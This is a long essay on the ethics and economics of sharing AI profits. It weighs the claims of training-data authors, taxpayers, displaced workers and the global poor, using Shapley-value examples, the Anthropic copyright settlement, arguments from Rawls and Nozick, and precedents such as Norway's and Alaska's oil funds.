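The model that suggested Rowan's molecule would have learned its chemistry from papers, patents and textbooks, and Alder probably paid very few of the people who wrote them. Many people think those writers have a claim on what the model earns. Senator Bernie Sanders made the point in June 2026, when he introduced a bill to give the American public half of the largest AI companies. He said in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on what tens of millions of people have created.

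The argument for a share is that AI models depend on human writing, art and code, and that people who supply something necessary and get nothing for it are owed part of what it earns. If so, the people who made the training data are owed a share of the income from AI.

Sanders combined two claims, either of which could succeed without the other. The first is that individual creators, such as novelists and programmers, are owed a share for the particular works they made. A company could in principle find and pay them. The second is that society is owed a share for humanity's collective knowledge, which nobody in particular made. Society has this claim because it inherited what earlier generations learned and funded research.

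### How much the models depend on human work

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) quotes a legal filing in which OpenAI said it "would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". That may be too strong, since *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) points to collections of public-domain and freely licensed text with hundreds of billions or even trillions of words. A company that used only these would need fewer permissions, although the text is quite different from ordinary web pages. The model would still depend on human work, because people wrote that text too.

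Kandpal and Raffel also estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a novel would cost $150 and the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, although its publisher spent about $32 million on the 15th edition. Even on these very low estimates, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model they studied, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4.

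Many of the recent datasets came to more than $10 billion, and Kandpal and Raffel concluded that only the wealthiest companies could afford to pay. The leading companies are much larger now. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $10 billion in less than two months.

Williams infers from these estimates that the training text accounts for most of the models' value, and that the work inside the AI companies is incidental in comparison. This doesn't follow, because the estimates measure what it would cost to replace the text, which can be very different from what the text adds. Replacing a city's roads would cost billions, but a courier firm that uses them does not owe the city most of its profit.

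People wrote most of the text used to train AI for other reasons, such as to get a degree or win an argument, and would have written it even if nobody had ever trained a model. Any payment for it now would therefore be economic rent, meaning payment beyond what was needed to get it written. The writers may still have a claim to a share, but they cannot base it on the need for incentives.

The incentive argument is stronger for text that nobody has written yet. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models a market with several creators and one AI firm, and finds that people lack the incentive to create if the firm may use everything for free. If that is right, companies should pay for new work even if they owe nothing for existing work.

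### What everyone inherited

People argued that society had a claim on private wealth long before language models existed. The economist Herbert Simon did so in response to the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs's proposal for a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Simon noted that people in rich countries earn far more than people in poor ones, and that laziness does not explain the gap. He attributed most of it to what he called social capital, mainly stored knowledge, including how to run organisations and governments. He estimated that social capital produces about 90% of income in rich societies, and thought that all their members own it jointly.

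Simon wrote that one could argue on moral grounds for a flat income tax of 90%, but he suggested that 70% would be enough in the United States. About half of the revenue would pay for every existing government programme, and the rest would give each inhabitant about $8,000 a year. People would keep 30% of their income, which he reckoned was three times what they had really earned. Van Parijs thought shared ownership of this kind promised a more direct justification for a basic income.

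Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly make a similar case in their book *Unjust Deserts*, which they summarise in *The Undeserving Rich*, an article in Dollars & Sense. An hour of work in the United States produces about fifteen times as much as it did in 1870, but people do not work fifteen times as hard. The economist Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that technical change, in the broadest sense, accounted for nearly 90% of the growth in productivity between 1909 and 1949. Alperovitz and Daly call the knowledge behind this growth an unearned gift from the past and ask why it should not benefit everyone more generously. The same argument applies to AI, since engineers as clever as Alder's could not have built anything like a language model in 1870.

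Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory Of Distributive Justice*, replies that this does not justify redistribution. One problem is that inherited knowledge explains why people today are richer than people in 1870, but not why one engineer is richer than another who read the same textbooks. But Simon thought that access to social capital is itself very unequal, because it depends on things like family connections and the society a person happens to belong to.

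The figure of 90% is harder to defend as a share. Output might fall by 90% without the knowledge, but it would fall by 100% without any workers. If each group could claim whatever would disappear without it, together they would claim 190% of the total. The same problem arose with the engineers and their data centre.

It is also unclear whether society owns the knowledge the way a state owns oil. Sanders compares his proposed fund with those of Norway and Alaska. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that those funds drew on resources the governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). A state can also sell a barrel of oil only once, whereas Alder can use calculus without leaving less of it for others. And if the heirs are all of humanity, including the programmer in Nairobi,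 a fund that paid only Americans would leave out most of the people whose knowledge was supposed to justify it.

Taxpayers have a more specific claim, because they paid for particular pieces of research. Alperovitz and Daly give the example of the internet, which began as an American defence project in the 1960s and still attracted little private investment in the 1980s. The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments often fund the riskiest early stages of a technology, while private investors take most of the reward.

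An AI company can answer that governments chose to fund this research and publish the results so that anybody could use them. Governments could still attach conditions to future grants, such as a small share of any profits, but it is harder to justify charging for research they already gave away. The company's claim that it repays the public through the tax on its profits is weaker, because every profitable company pays that tax, whether or not it built on public research.

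### Dividing what nobody could make alone

If contributors are owed something, we need a way to work out how much. The most common one in research on training data is the Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of cooperation. If the parties joined a project one at a time, each would add some amount to its value on arrival. A party's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining.

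*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the formula for the share of party i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S with i) − V(S)]

There are n parties, and the sum runs over every group S that does not include party i. |S| is the number of parties in S, and V is the value that a group can produce. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

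This method meets four conditions that many people would accept for a fair division. It divides the whole value among the parties. Parties that contribute equally receive equal amounts, and a party that adds nothing receives nothing. If there are two projects, each party receives the sum of what it would receive from each separately.

Now suppose that either Alder or Birch can turn the body of human text into a model worth 100. Producing anything requires the text and at least one company, and a second company adds nothing. The text and the two companies can join in six possible orders.

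| Order of joining | Who adds the 100 |
|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, text | The text |
| Birch, Alder, text | The text |
| Alder, text, Birch | The text |
| Birch, text, Alder | The text |
| Text, Alder, Birch | Alder |
| Text, Birch, Alder | Birch |

The text adds the 100 in four of the six orders, so its share is 66.7. Alder and Birch each add it in one order, so they get 16.7 each. If Alder were the only company that could build the model, there would be two orders, and Alder and the text would get 50 each. With ten companies, the text would get 90.9 and each company 0.9. The text's share rises with the number of companies because they can replace one another but nothing can replace the text. A company in a close race can claim so little of a technology's value for the same reason.

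The result depends heavily on who counts as a party. If Alder is the only company but its models also need chips from a single supplier, counting that supplier as a party cuts the text's share from a half to a third. Alder already pays for its chips, though, so it seems fairer to subtract that cost first and divide only what remains.

### Ten million writers

The text is really the work of many parties. Suppose ten million people wrote it, Alder is the only company, and the model is worth $100 billion. For simplicity, suppose also that every writer's work is equally useful and that the model needs some minimum number of writers, no matter which ones. If that many have already joined when Alder arrives, Alder adds the whole $100 billion. Otherwise, the writer who brings the number up to the minimum adds it.

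| How many writers the model needs | All writers together | Each writer |
|---|---|---|
| All ten million | Almost $100 billion | $10,000 |
| Any five million | $50 billion | $5,000 |
| Any 100,000 | $1 billion | $100 |
| Any 1,000 | $10 million | $1 |

So each writer's share shrinks towards zero as the writers become easier to replace. If any 100,000 of the ten million writers are enough, there is a 99% chance that enough have joined before Alder, and Alder gets 99% of the money. If a single writer then withdrew, the model would be just as good. Alder could truthfully tell each writer that it does not need them, even though it needs at least 100,000 of them.

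The writers would get much more if they bargained together. Alder could not replace a union that controlled all ten million texts, so the union's share would be $50 billion, or $5,000 for each member instead of $100. This is part of the appeal of "data as labour", which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and colleagues proposed in 2018. They wanted companies to treat people who supply data more like workers, who are paid and can bargain together.

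But nobody in the union has written anything more. If the Shapley value is meant to show what people deserve for their contribution, it should not rise fiftyfold because they joined a union. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) addresses a version of this problem in which a copyright owner changes its share by splitting the same data among several shell companies. It proposes a modified formula that rewards the individual pieces of data however their owners group them. That would prevent this tactic, but somebody would still have to decide whether the writers count separately or together.

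Calculating the shares exactly is also difficult in practice, because a company would need to know how good a model it could train from every possible group of sources. Thirty sources already make more than a billion groups. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* instead estimates the shares from 64 random orders of the sources, using small stand-in models. Real texts also differ in value. An expert's notes on a rare disease, for example, might be worth far more than another hotel review.

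### What companies have paid for

AI companies pay for some text. Kandpal and Raffel list deals from 2023 and 2024 with publishers such as Wiley and Vox Media, and with platforms such as Reddit. The money goes to whoever controls access to a large collection. Reddit, for example, sells licences to posts that its users wrote. Kandpal and Raffel note that most training text still comes from authors who receive nothing, and that few web pages record who wrote them in machine-readable form.

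The picture agency Shutterstock shares some of its income from AI with its photographers through a Contributor Fund. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* explains how such payments can lead photographers to lose customers. In its model, a site sells work by two photographers, one better than the other, along with images from an AI system trained on both. If the site pays nothing for training data, the weaker photographer stays only as long as her pictures sell. The site doesn't want to lose her data, so it keeps the price of photographs low enough for people to buy hers.

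Once the site has to pay for data, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The site can then raise the price of photographs, and her customers switch to the AI. She and the better photographer both make more money than before, but customers are worse off. The contributors get what they asked for, but one of them no longer sells photographs and supplies only data. The model assumes that photographers can withdraw their data by leaving. People whose old posts are already in a public web archive cannot, so companies have much less reason to pay them.

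Others want to pay for each use. *Dream machine* (2026) describes Musical AI, a start-up that raised $4.5 million in January 2026. The company plans to calculate how much each input contributed to a model's output and to charge for a licence on that basis.

A data dividend would pay everyone who might have contributed from a common fund, so no one would need to trace individual contributions. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) mentions the idea as a way of spreading the gains more fairly. All the creative workers in its sample wanted payment if a company trained a model on their work, but a dividend might disappoint them. If Anthropic paid out 5% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, each person in the world would get roughly 40 cents a year, from a total of about $3.4 billion. A dividend would also pay people who have never written anything, so it fits society's claim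 better than an author's.

### The Anthropic settlement

The best-known payment to authors came from a lawsuit that the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed against Anthropic in 2024. A federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. It covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, before costs and fees, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By April, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works.

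In the Anthropic copyright settlement, the lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees. The judge thought this would be a windfall given the hours they had worked, and cut it to about $101.6 million, or about $210 for each work, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Authors and publishers divide what is left of the settlement according to their contracts or a default split.

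The $3,000 is compensation for piracy, not a price for training data. Another judge in the case had ruled in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books through pirate websites (AP, 2026). Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released language models had trained on the two pirated collections. Under the 2025 ruling's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of a novel and trains on it may owe the author nothing beyond the price of the book.

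The settlement also leaves out most contributors. It covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Several Italian publishers asked the court to widen the list, but the judge refused. Blog posts, code and forum comments were never part of the case.

*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors consider the money small compensation for a large and continuing threat. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Williams calls such sums a pittance next to the trillions that AI companies hope to earn. But the payment per work is four times the legal minimum of $750, and a trial might have left the authors with nothing. They also keep the right to sue over what Anthropic's models produce, and over anything the company has done since 25 August 2025.

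### Does learning from public work create a debt?

A chemistry student can read a thousand free papers, get a well-paid job and owe the authors nothing except perhaps a citation. AI companies can argue that their models do much the same, because the models learn from what people chose to publish and mostly produce something new.

Williams replies that only AI can exploit the common stock of information on an industrial scale. The student can take one job, whereas Alder can sell the same skill to millions of customers at once, including the customers of the people it learned from. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that a company that trains AI on a creator's life's work can imitate their style and threaten their livelihood.

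This harm is real, but it doesn't quite support the claim. A translator who loses work to AI suffers the same loss whether or not the model was trained on her translations. A call-centre worker can suffer that loss too, even if no model was trained on anything he said. If they should be compensated, it is for what they lost, and has little to do with what they contributed.

A better reply appeals to consent. Many website owners use a file to ask automated programs to stay away, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that AI developers routinely ignore these requests. People who made that request have a stronger complaint than people who posted freely. But someone whose refusal is ignored has mainly lost the right to refuse, and it takes a further argument to show that this loss entitles them to a share of the profits.

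Nozick objected more generally that people cannot create a debt by handing out benefits nobody asked for. Someone who gives you a book cannot then demand money for it. In another example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, and after 138 days it is your turn. You have sometimes enjoyed the music, but Nozick thought you had no duty to take part. According to the Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society*, he also applied this to inherited knowledge. We all benefit from languages and institutions that long-forgotten people created, but this does not leave us with "a general floating debt" that society can collect.

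Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, answers that receiving a benefit differs from accepting it. Suppose Jones's neighbours dig a well and share the cost. Jones refuses to contribute but takes water from it every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. Simmons thinks Jones now owes his share of the cost, although he never agreed to anything, because he went out of his way to get the water.

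AI companies look more like Jones than like someone who overhears music through a window, because they sent out programs to collect the text. Saying that copying leaves the original where it was doesn't help them, since nobody missed Jones's water either.

But Jones's neighbours had a joint project whose burdens the members shared. Wikipedia and free software are quite like this. The GNU General Public License, a widely used software licence, lets anyone build on a program so long as they release the result on the same terms. Someone who posted a hotel review was not part of any such project. Where there is a joint project, doing your part may mean giving back in kind. A company that learned from free software might do its part better by releasing its model for anyone to use than by sending each programmer a few dollars.

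Simmons's distinction gives less support to society's claim as an heir. Nobody can avoid benefiting from their language or from past science, so on his account most people have only received these things. The philosopher George Klosko replies that merely receiving a benefit can create a duty if the benefit is essential to an acceptable life, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*. Klosko had in mind things like physical security, but basic knowledge might qualify too. The encyclopedia adds that the duty may then come from the importance of providing such goods to everyone rather than from fair play.

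Finally, contributors already gain as users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the surplus of American users at about $172 billion a year, more than a hundred times the Anthropic settlement. This is a fairly strong reply to society's claim, because the public that inherited the knowledge is largely the same public that now gets cheap and useful AI. It is a much weaker reply to a particular author's claim. A farmer who buys bread still expects the baker to pay for the wheat. A novelist who never uses AI gains nothing this way, while a daily user who has never published anything gains as much as one whose work trained it.

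## Do people who contributed nothing have a claim?

A farmer in Malawi who has never been online wrote none of the text that AI models learned from, and perhaps none of her taxes paid for AI research. Any claim she has to a share of the gains must rest on something other than her contribution. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that she has such a claim. In their view, everyone is entitled to material benefits from transformative technology, not just an opportunity to benefit. They use several arguments because most of the arguments cover only some people or situations.

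### Making the worst-off as well off as possible

Rawls asked which rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. He thought they would first protect equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then adopt the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

For example, a country might have to choose between four taxes on AI profits. The numbers in the table are invented.

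| Tax on AI profits | Income of the worst-off | Income of a typical shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | $900,000 |
| 40% | $24,000 | $600,000 |
| 70% | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| 100% | $14,000 | $14,000 |

The difference principle favours the 40% tax, even though shareholders then get 25 times as much as the worst-off. Higher taxes discourage so much investment that the worst-off also get less. Having no tax does not satisfy the principle, even if AI has raised the lowest incomes from $10,000 to $12,000, because another policy would have raised them further.

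Rawls applied the principle only to the "basic structure" of society, its main institutions, such as the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy. An AI company might object that it is a private business, not one of these institutions. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) answers that AI now shapes how the institutions work. Algorithms help decide who gets bail, welfare payments or a mortgage.

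Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that such systems meet both of Rawls's reasons for regulating an institution. First, many separate transactions can add up to so much inequality that poor people have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. Second, some institutions profoundly affect people's chances in life. Gabriel concludes that an AI system in such a role should do more for the worst-off than any alternative design. Taxing companies afterwards is not enough, because money cannot undo every harm. If a welfare system keeps marking honest people as suspected cheats, a larger payment will not restore their standing.

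This argument works best for AI that makes decisions about people. Gabriel admits that the case for extending it to other systems is inconclusive, so it may not cover a model that mainly writes software. But a claim to the profits does not depend on what the company sells, because the tax and property laws that determine who keeps them are part of the basic structure in any case.

Nozick objected that the difference principle treats goods as if they came from nowhere, when people made them and already have claims to them. He allowed that the principle might be plausible for goods that fell from heaven like manna. If AI did all the work, its output would be more like manna than anything in today's economy is, though the AI's owners could still say that they had paid for the chips.

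Even if Rawls was right, his difference principle gives the farmer in Malawi no claim on the gains of AI companies in America. Rawls applied the principle within a society and rejected it between countries.

### What people need

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. By Nozick's standard they wronged nobody, because the women they did not treat were no worse off than if the forceps had never existed. Many people would think those women had a claim to the invention anyway, simply because they would die without it.

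Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast this with the modern seat belt, which the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and the design has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

They base the claim from need on human rights to things like food, health care and education. If a technology is the only or best feasible way to secure such a right, people without the technology have a claim on whoever controls it. On one common view, the duty to help falls first on a person's own government, and if it cannot or will not act, the duty passes to others who can, such as richer countries or companies. The authors accept that few human rights depend on AI today, but they expect more to do so if AI becomes as important as electricity.

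This claim is limited because it ends once people have enough, even if AI companies go on to earn trillions. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If they are $1 a day short on average, closing the gap would take roughly $300 billion a year, slightly more than NVIDIA's annual profit at its latest quarterly rate.

The main difficulty is that a claim based on need is not specific to AI. The farmer has just as good a claim on the heir to an oil fortune. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology is an especially powerful way to help, and that other people are failing to do their part. These are good reasons for AI companies to act now. But they also suggest that the companies owe money because they are rich, in which case a general tax on wealth would work as well as a special rule for AI.

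A more open-ended argument is that people ought to do something extraordinarily good if it costs them little. This could require an AI company to keep sharing after everyone's basic needs are met. But it is unclear what counts as little. With $10 billion, a company could give 27 million people an extra dollar a day for a year. The cost may seem small compared with that benefit, but it is about 15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the cost relative to the benefit matters most, while some philosophers hold that the absolute cost always matters too.

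### Workers who lose their living

Displaced workers can claim compensation for a loss, whether or not they are poor. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites research that attributes more than half of the change in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2020 to automation. If AI can do most jobs, displaced workers may be unable to find other work.

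Full compensation for lost earnings would be $300,000 for a translator whose income has fallen from $50,000 to $30,000 a year and who has 15 years left until retirement. Economists often defend a disruptive technology by saying that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but the translator can fairly reply that this is a poor defence if the winners never pay.

As Nozick held, people do not normally owe anything to those they outcompete. If innovators had to compensate everyone they outcompeted, many useful products would never reach the market.

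The translator therefore has a better claim against society than against the AI company, because society chose rules that let the technology spread and most of its members gain from cheaper services. Similarly, from 1962 the United States' Trade Adjustment Assistance programme helped workers who lost their jobs to imports, without treating the importers as wrongdoers.

Compensating people for lost pay would have some odd results. A displaced lawyer would receive far more than a displaced cleaner, and a student who had trained for a job that no longer exists would have no lost salary to claim. It would also be hard to prove that AI had caused a particular loss. A minimum income for everyone would avoid these problems but would leave many workers worse off than before.

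Workers abroad have another problem, because if an American model replaces a call-centre worker in the Philippines, her government may be unable to tax the company that profits.

### Everyone who bears the risk

A terrorist who used AI to design a virus could kill people who had never used AI or agreed to its development. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a forum summary of a policy paper, argues that if you force people to take a risk, it is only fair to give them a share of the reward. By this argument, everyone should get a share, since an existential risk threatens everyone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions the same argument for international sharing.

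This claim may appeal even to people who reject Rawls, because it doesn't depend on the idea that equality matters. Nozick himself spent a chapter on when people may impose risks on others and what compensation they might owe.

But nobody knows how large the claim is. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, a one in 1,000 chance of death is worth $10,000. Paying that to everyone alive would cost about $82 trillion, or roughly 70% of what the world produces in a year. If the chance were one in 100,000, the payment would be $100 each and the total $820 billion. A flat sum seems fairer than a payment based on what people would accept, because poor people tend to accept less money for the same danger, and the farmer would get less than an American.

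The argument from risk gives people who get little from AI a stronger claim than it gives people who already benefit. An AI company could reply that everybody imposes risks on everybody else. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians without paying them, and most pedestrians benefit from a world with cars. That is a reasonable reply to the company's regular users, but a weak one to people who get little from AI.

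A deeper objection is that paying people does not make it acceptable to endanger them. A factory may not poison a village just because it sends each resident a cheque. If AI might kill a large part of humanity, people have a claim to safety and to a say in whether to take that risk before they have a claim to a dividend, which could not compensate those who died.

### Does advanced AI belong to humanity?

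Some proposals give everyone a claim from the start. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought everyone should share the gains because everyone would bear the risk.

Bostrom also expected the gains to be so large that sharing them would be easy. If the economy became a hundred times larger than today's, 1% of its output would equal everything the world now produces, or about $14,000 a person. Owners who gave up that 1% would hardly notice, although someone who rejects the principle could still ask why they should be forced to share.

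The shared benefit principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, says that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." The Asilomar principles came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk. For *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Conn (2018) asked several researchers what they thought of the shared benefit principle. The psychologist Joshua Greene said the point was to tell whoever builds advanced AI first "It's not yours," before anyone knows who that will be.

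The Asilomar principle's wording is much weaker than Greene's explanation of it. A company that gave everyone a free chatbot and kept trillions in profit could say that it had benefited as many people as possible. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried instead that counting how many people benefit could justify serious harm to a few. Neither the Asilomar principle nor Bostrom's specifies how much each person should receive.

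International law has gone further for the deep seabed. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that minerals beyond any country's waters should belong to everyone. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea and called the seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority licenses mining and must share the proceeds fairly, with particular regard to poorer countries.

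By late 2025 the authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but none for commercial mining, so it had collected no mining royalties and had almost nothing to share. The United States never joined the convention, partly because it objected to the original rules on sharing technology and revenue. A similar treaty for AI would achieve little without the United States, where many of the leading companies are based.

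AI also differs from the seabed because people had to build it. René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, regarded science as part of humanity's common heritage, and the declaration gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science. But owning scientific knowledge in common does not obviously mean owning every machine that people build with it.

Natural resources may provide a better link. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument from contribution may not cover people such as remote islanders unless humanity owns some of the resources that go into technology. They trace common ownership to Thomas Paine and to Catholic social teaching, citing Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about protecting people in the age of AI. The Church has long taught that the earth's goods are meant for everyone and that private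 owners have duties to others. On this view, AI companies might owe everyone a payment for the minerals and land they use, which would usually be much less than a share of all their profits.

### Fellow citizens and everyone else

Senator Sanders bases his argument on humanity's knowledge, but his bill would pay only people in America. If a $7 trillion fund paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $820. Divided among everyone in the world, the same money would come to about $34 each. That is not much to most Americans, but it is at least eleven days' income for someone living on less than $3 a day.

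There is a serious case for putting fellow citizens first. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that a state owes its citizens more because it forces them to obey laws it makes in their name. On his view, people elsewhere have a claim to basic humanitarian help but not to an equal share. Citizens also support one another through taxes and public services. A nurse in Ohio helps pay for the courts and power grids that American AI companies use, and she could lose her job under laws her government passed.

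But nobody chooses where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. They also argue that the world economy has some of the features that create duties of justice within a state. People in different countries cooperate through trade, and governments enforce the trade rules with sanctions. The farmer in Malawi is subject to these rules but had almost no say in them.

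The rules of the world economy control a foreigner's life less fully than her own government does, so Nagel could accept some duties to her and still put citizens first. But special duties mainly govern how people use what is already theirs. Parents may spend their own money on their children before helping strangers, but not an inheritance that belongs partly to their cousins.

Likewise, special duties cannot justify paying only Americans from an inheritance that belongs to all of humanity. Sanders's bill would be easier to defend on the basis of American contributions, such as taxpayer-funded research. Or the United States could collect the money, because it has the power to, and share part of it with people abroad. Under either change, Americans could still get a larger share.

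### What countries could share

Dennis and colleagues use the term "benefit sharing" for efforts to speed up other countries' access to the benefits of AI. Governments and companies can share access to AI systems, the resources to build them, or money. Some supporters want to reduce poverty, some want poorer countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves, and some want to win allies for their own country.

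Sharing access is the simplest option, because the systems already exist. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access. More open access could help criminals, and a country that depends on a foreign system would suffer if the supplier cut it off.

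Sharing compute would give poorer countries more control. Several governments could pay for a common pool of chips, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN, or a donor could pay for cloud computing. Local developers could then build models for languages and diseases that large companies neglect. But chips are scarce, and sharing them could bring more competitors into a race in which developers neglect safety. Donors could monitor how recipients use the chips, but this would reduce the independence that sharing was meant to provide.

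Money is the most flexible, since a government or family can spend it on whatever they need most. For the farmer in Malawi, cash would probably be worth more than a chatbot subscription or a data centre in the capital. Money also creates fewer security risks. But rich countries seldom give as much as they promise. The UN asks them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023.

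Deliberate sharing may be partly unnecessary. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes it from the spread of benefits through markets. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded free models, and the price of using the best ones has fallen quickly. Markets can therefore bring the farmer cheap advice about her crops once she has a phone and an internet connection, but they will not bring her a share of the profits.

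Self-interest could make rich countries more willing to share. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests offering AI resources to states that sign a safety treaty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international body that would buy or build AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack them. Membership could depend on accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

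Bargains like these are easier to enforce than a moral duty, but they favour countries with something to offer. A state that could build a dangerous rival system would get a better deal than Malawi, regardless of which country's people had the greater need. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a powerful state could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then lift the restriction in return for political favours.

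Actual commitments have been small. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries, about as much as Anthropic now takes in every 13 hours. China has made "shared benefits" one of the principles of its plan for governing AI. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a global dialogue on AI governance, where poorer countries can make their case, but the dialogue provides no money. African governments have mostly asked for the means to build AI themselves. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from governments, companies and charities.

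## How have earlier windfalls been shared, and does sharing discourage discovery?

Rich countries have promised poorer ones little of the gains from AI, but governments have long shared other windfalls. Norway has saved more than $2 trillion from the oil under its seabed. Yellowstone National Park got nothing for a bacterium that helped a drug company earn billions. Such cases suggest roughly how much of a windfall the public can take before people stop looking for the next one.

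### Treasure and golden meteors

The Roman emperor Hadrian ruled that someone who found treasure by chance on another person's land should share it equally with the landowner. French law still contains a version of this rule. In England the state can claim treasure, but a museum that wants it has to pay the market value, which the finder and the landowner usually split. In 2009 Terry Herbert used a metal detector to find thousands of pieces of Anglo-Saxon gold and silver on Fred Johnson's farm in Staffordshire. The two men shared almost £3.3 million, and the hoard became public property.

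American law taxes finders. In 1964 a couple found $4,467 inside a piano they had bought for $15, and a court later ruled that they owed income tax on the money.

In *Windfalls*, the legal scholar Kades (1999) worked out when taking such gains does harm. Kades defined a windfall as a gain that does not depend on work, planning or anything else productive that society wants to reward. If the state takes a farmer's wheat, the farmer will stop planting. If it takes a golden meteor that fell on the farm, farmers will not change how they farm, because the chance of a meteor was never a reason to farm. But taking something that people search for may stop them from searching.

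By this reasoning, Herbert had a better case for a reward than Johnson, who only owned the field, although Herbert needed his permission to enter it. Someone also has to report a find, even if it is a meteor. In 2015 two men with metal detectors found a Viking hoard in Herefordshire and secretly sold coins from it. Both went to prison, but most of the coins are still missing. More finders are likely to sell in secret if the state takes everything they report.

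Kades also noted that some rents are not windfalls. A star athlete may earn far more than it would take to keep them playing, but they trained for years. *The Return of Windfall Taxation*, by Diniz Magalhães and De Lillo, applies a similar distinction to oil. A company that finds a new field took risks to find it, whereas a sudden rise in the oil price is simply a bonus.

### Oil in Norway and Alaska

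Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, compared with 22% for ordinary companies, and also owns large stakes in the oil fields. Oil companies keep drilling because the 22% of profits they keep can still be a lot of money.

Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. The fund held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is almost 4 million kroner, or more than $400,000, for each resident, but residents receive no cheques. Under a rule from 2001, governments should on average spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they now put at 3%. This gives them about 660 billion kroner a year for public services and leaves the rest for later generations.

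The value of Norway's sovereign wealth fund depends on financial markets. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) attributes a third-quarter loss of more than $30 billion to higher interest rates. The government spends so little of the fund each year that it can wait for prices to recover.

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties in the Permanent Fund. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund has grown from an initial $734,000 to $91.9 billion. The $3.8 billion it sent to the state was about two-thirds of the money legislators could spend as they liked.

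Part of this money goes directly to residents, who have received a yearly dividend since 1982. According to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), the 2026 dividend was $1,000, plus $200 towards energy bills. Everyone eligible gets the same amount, however rich they are.

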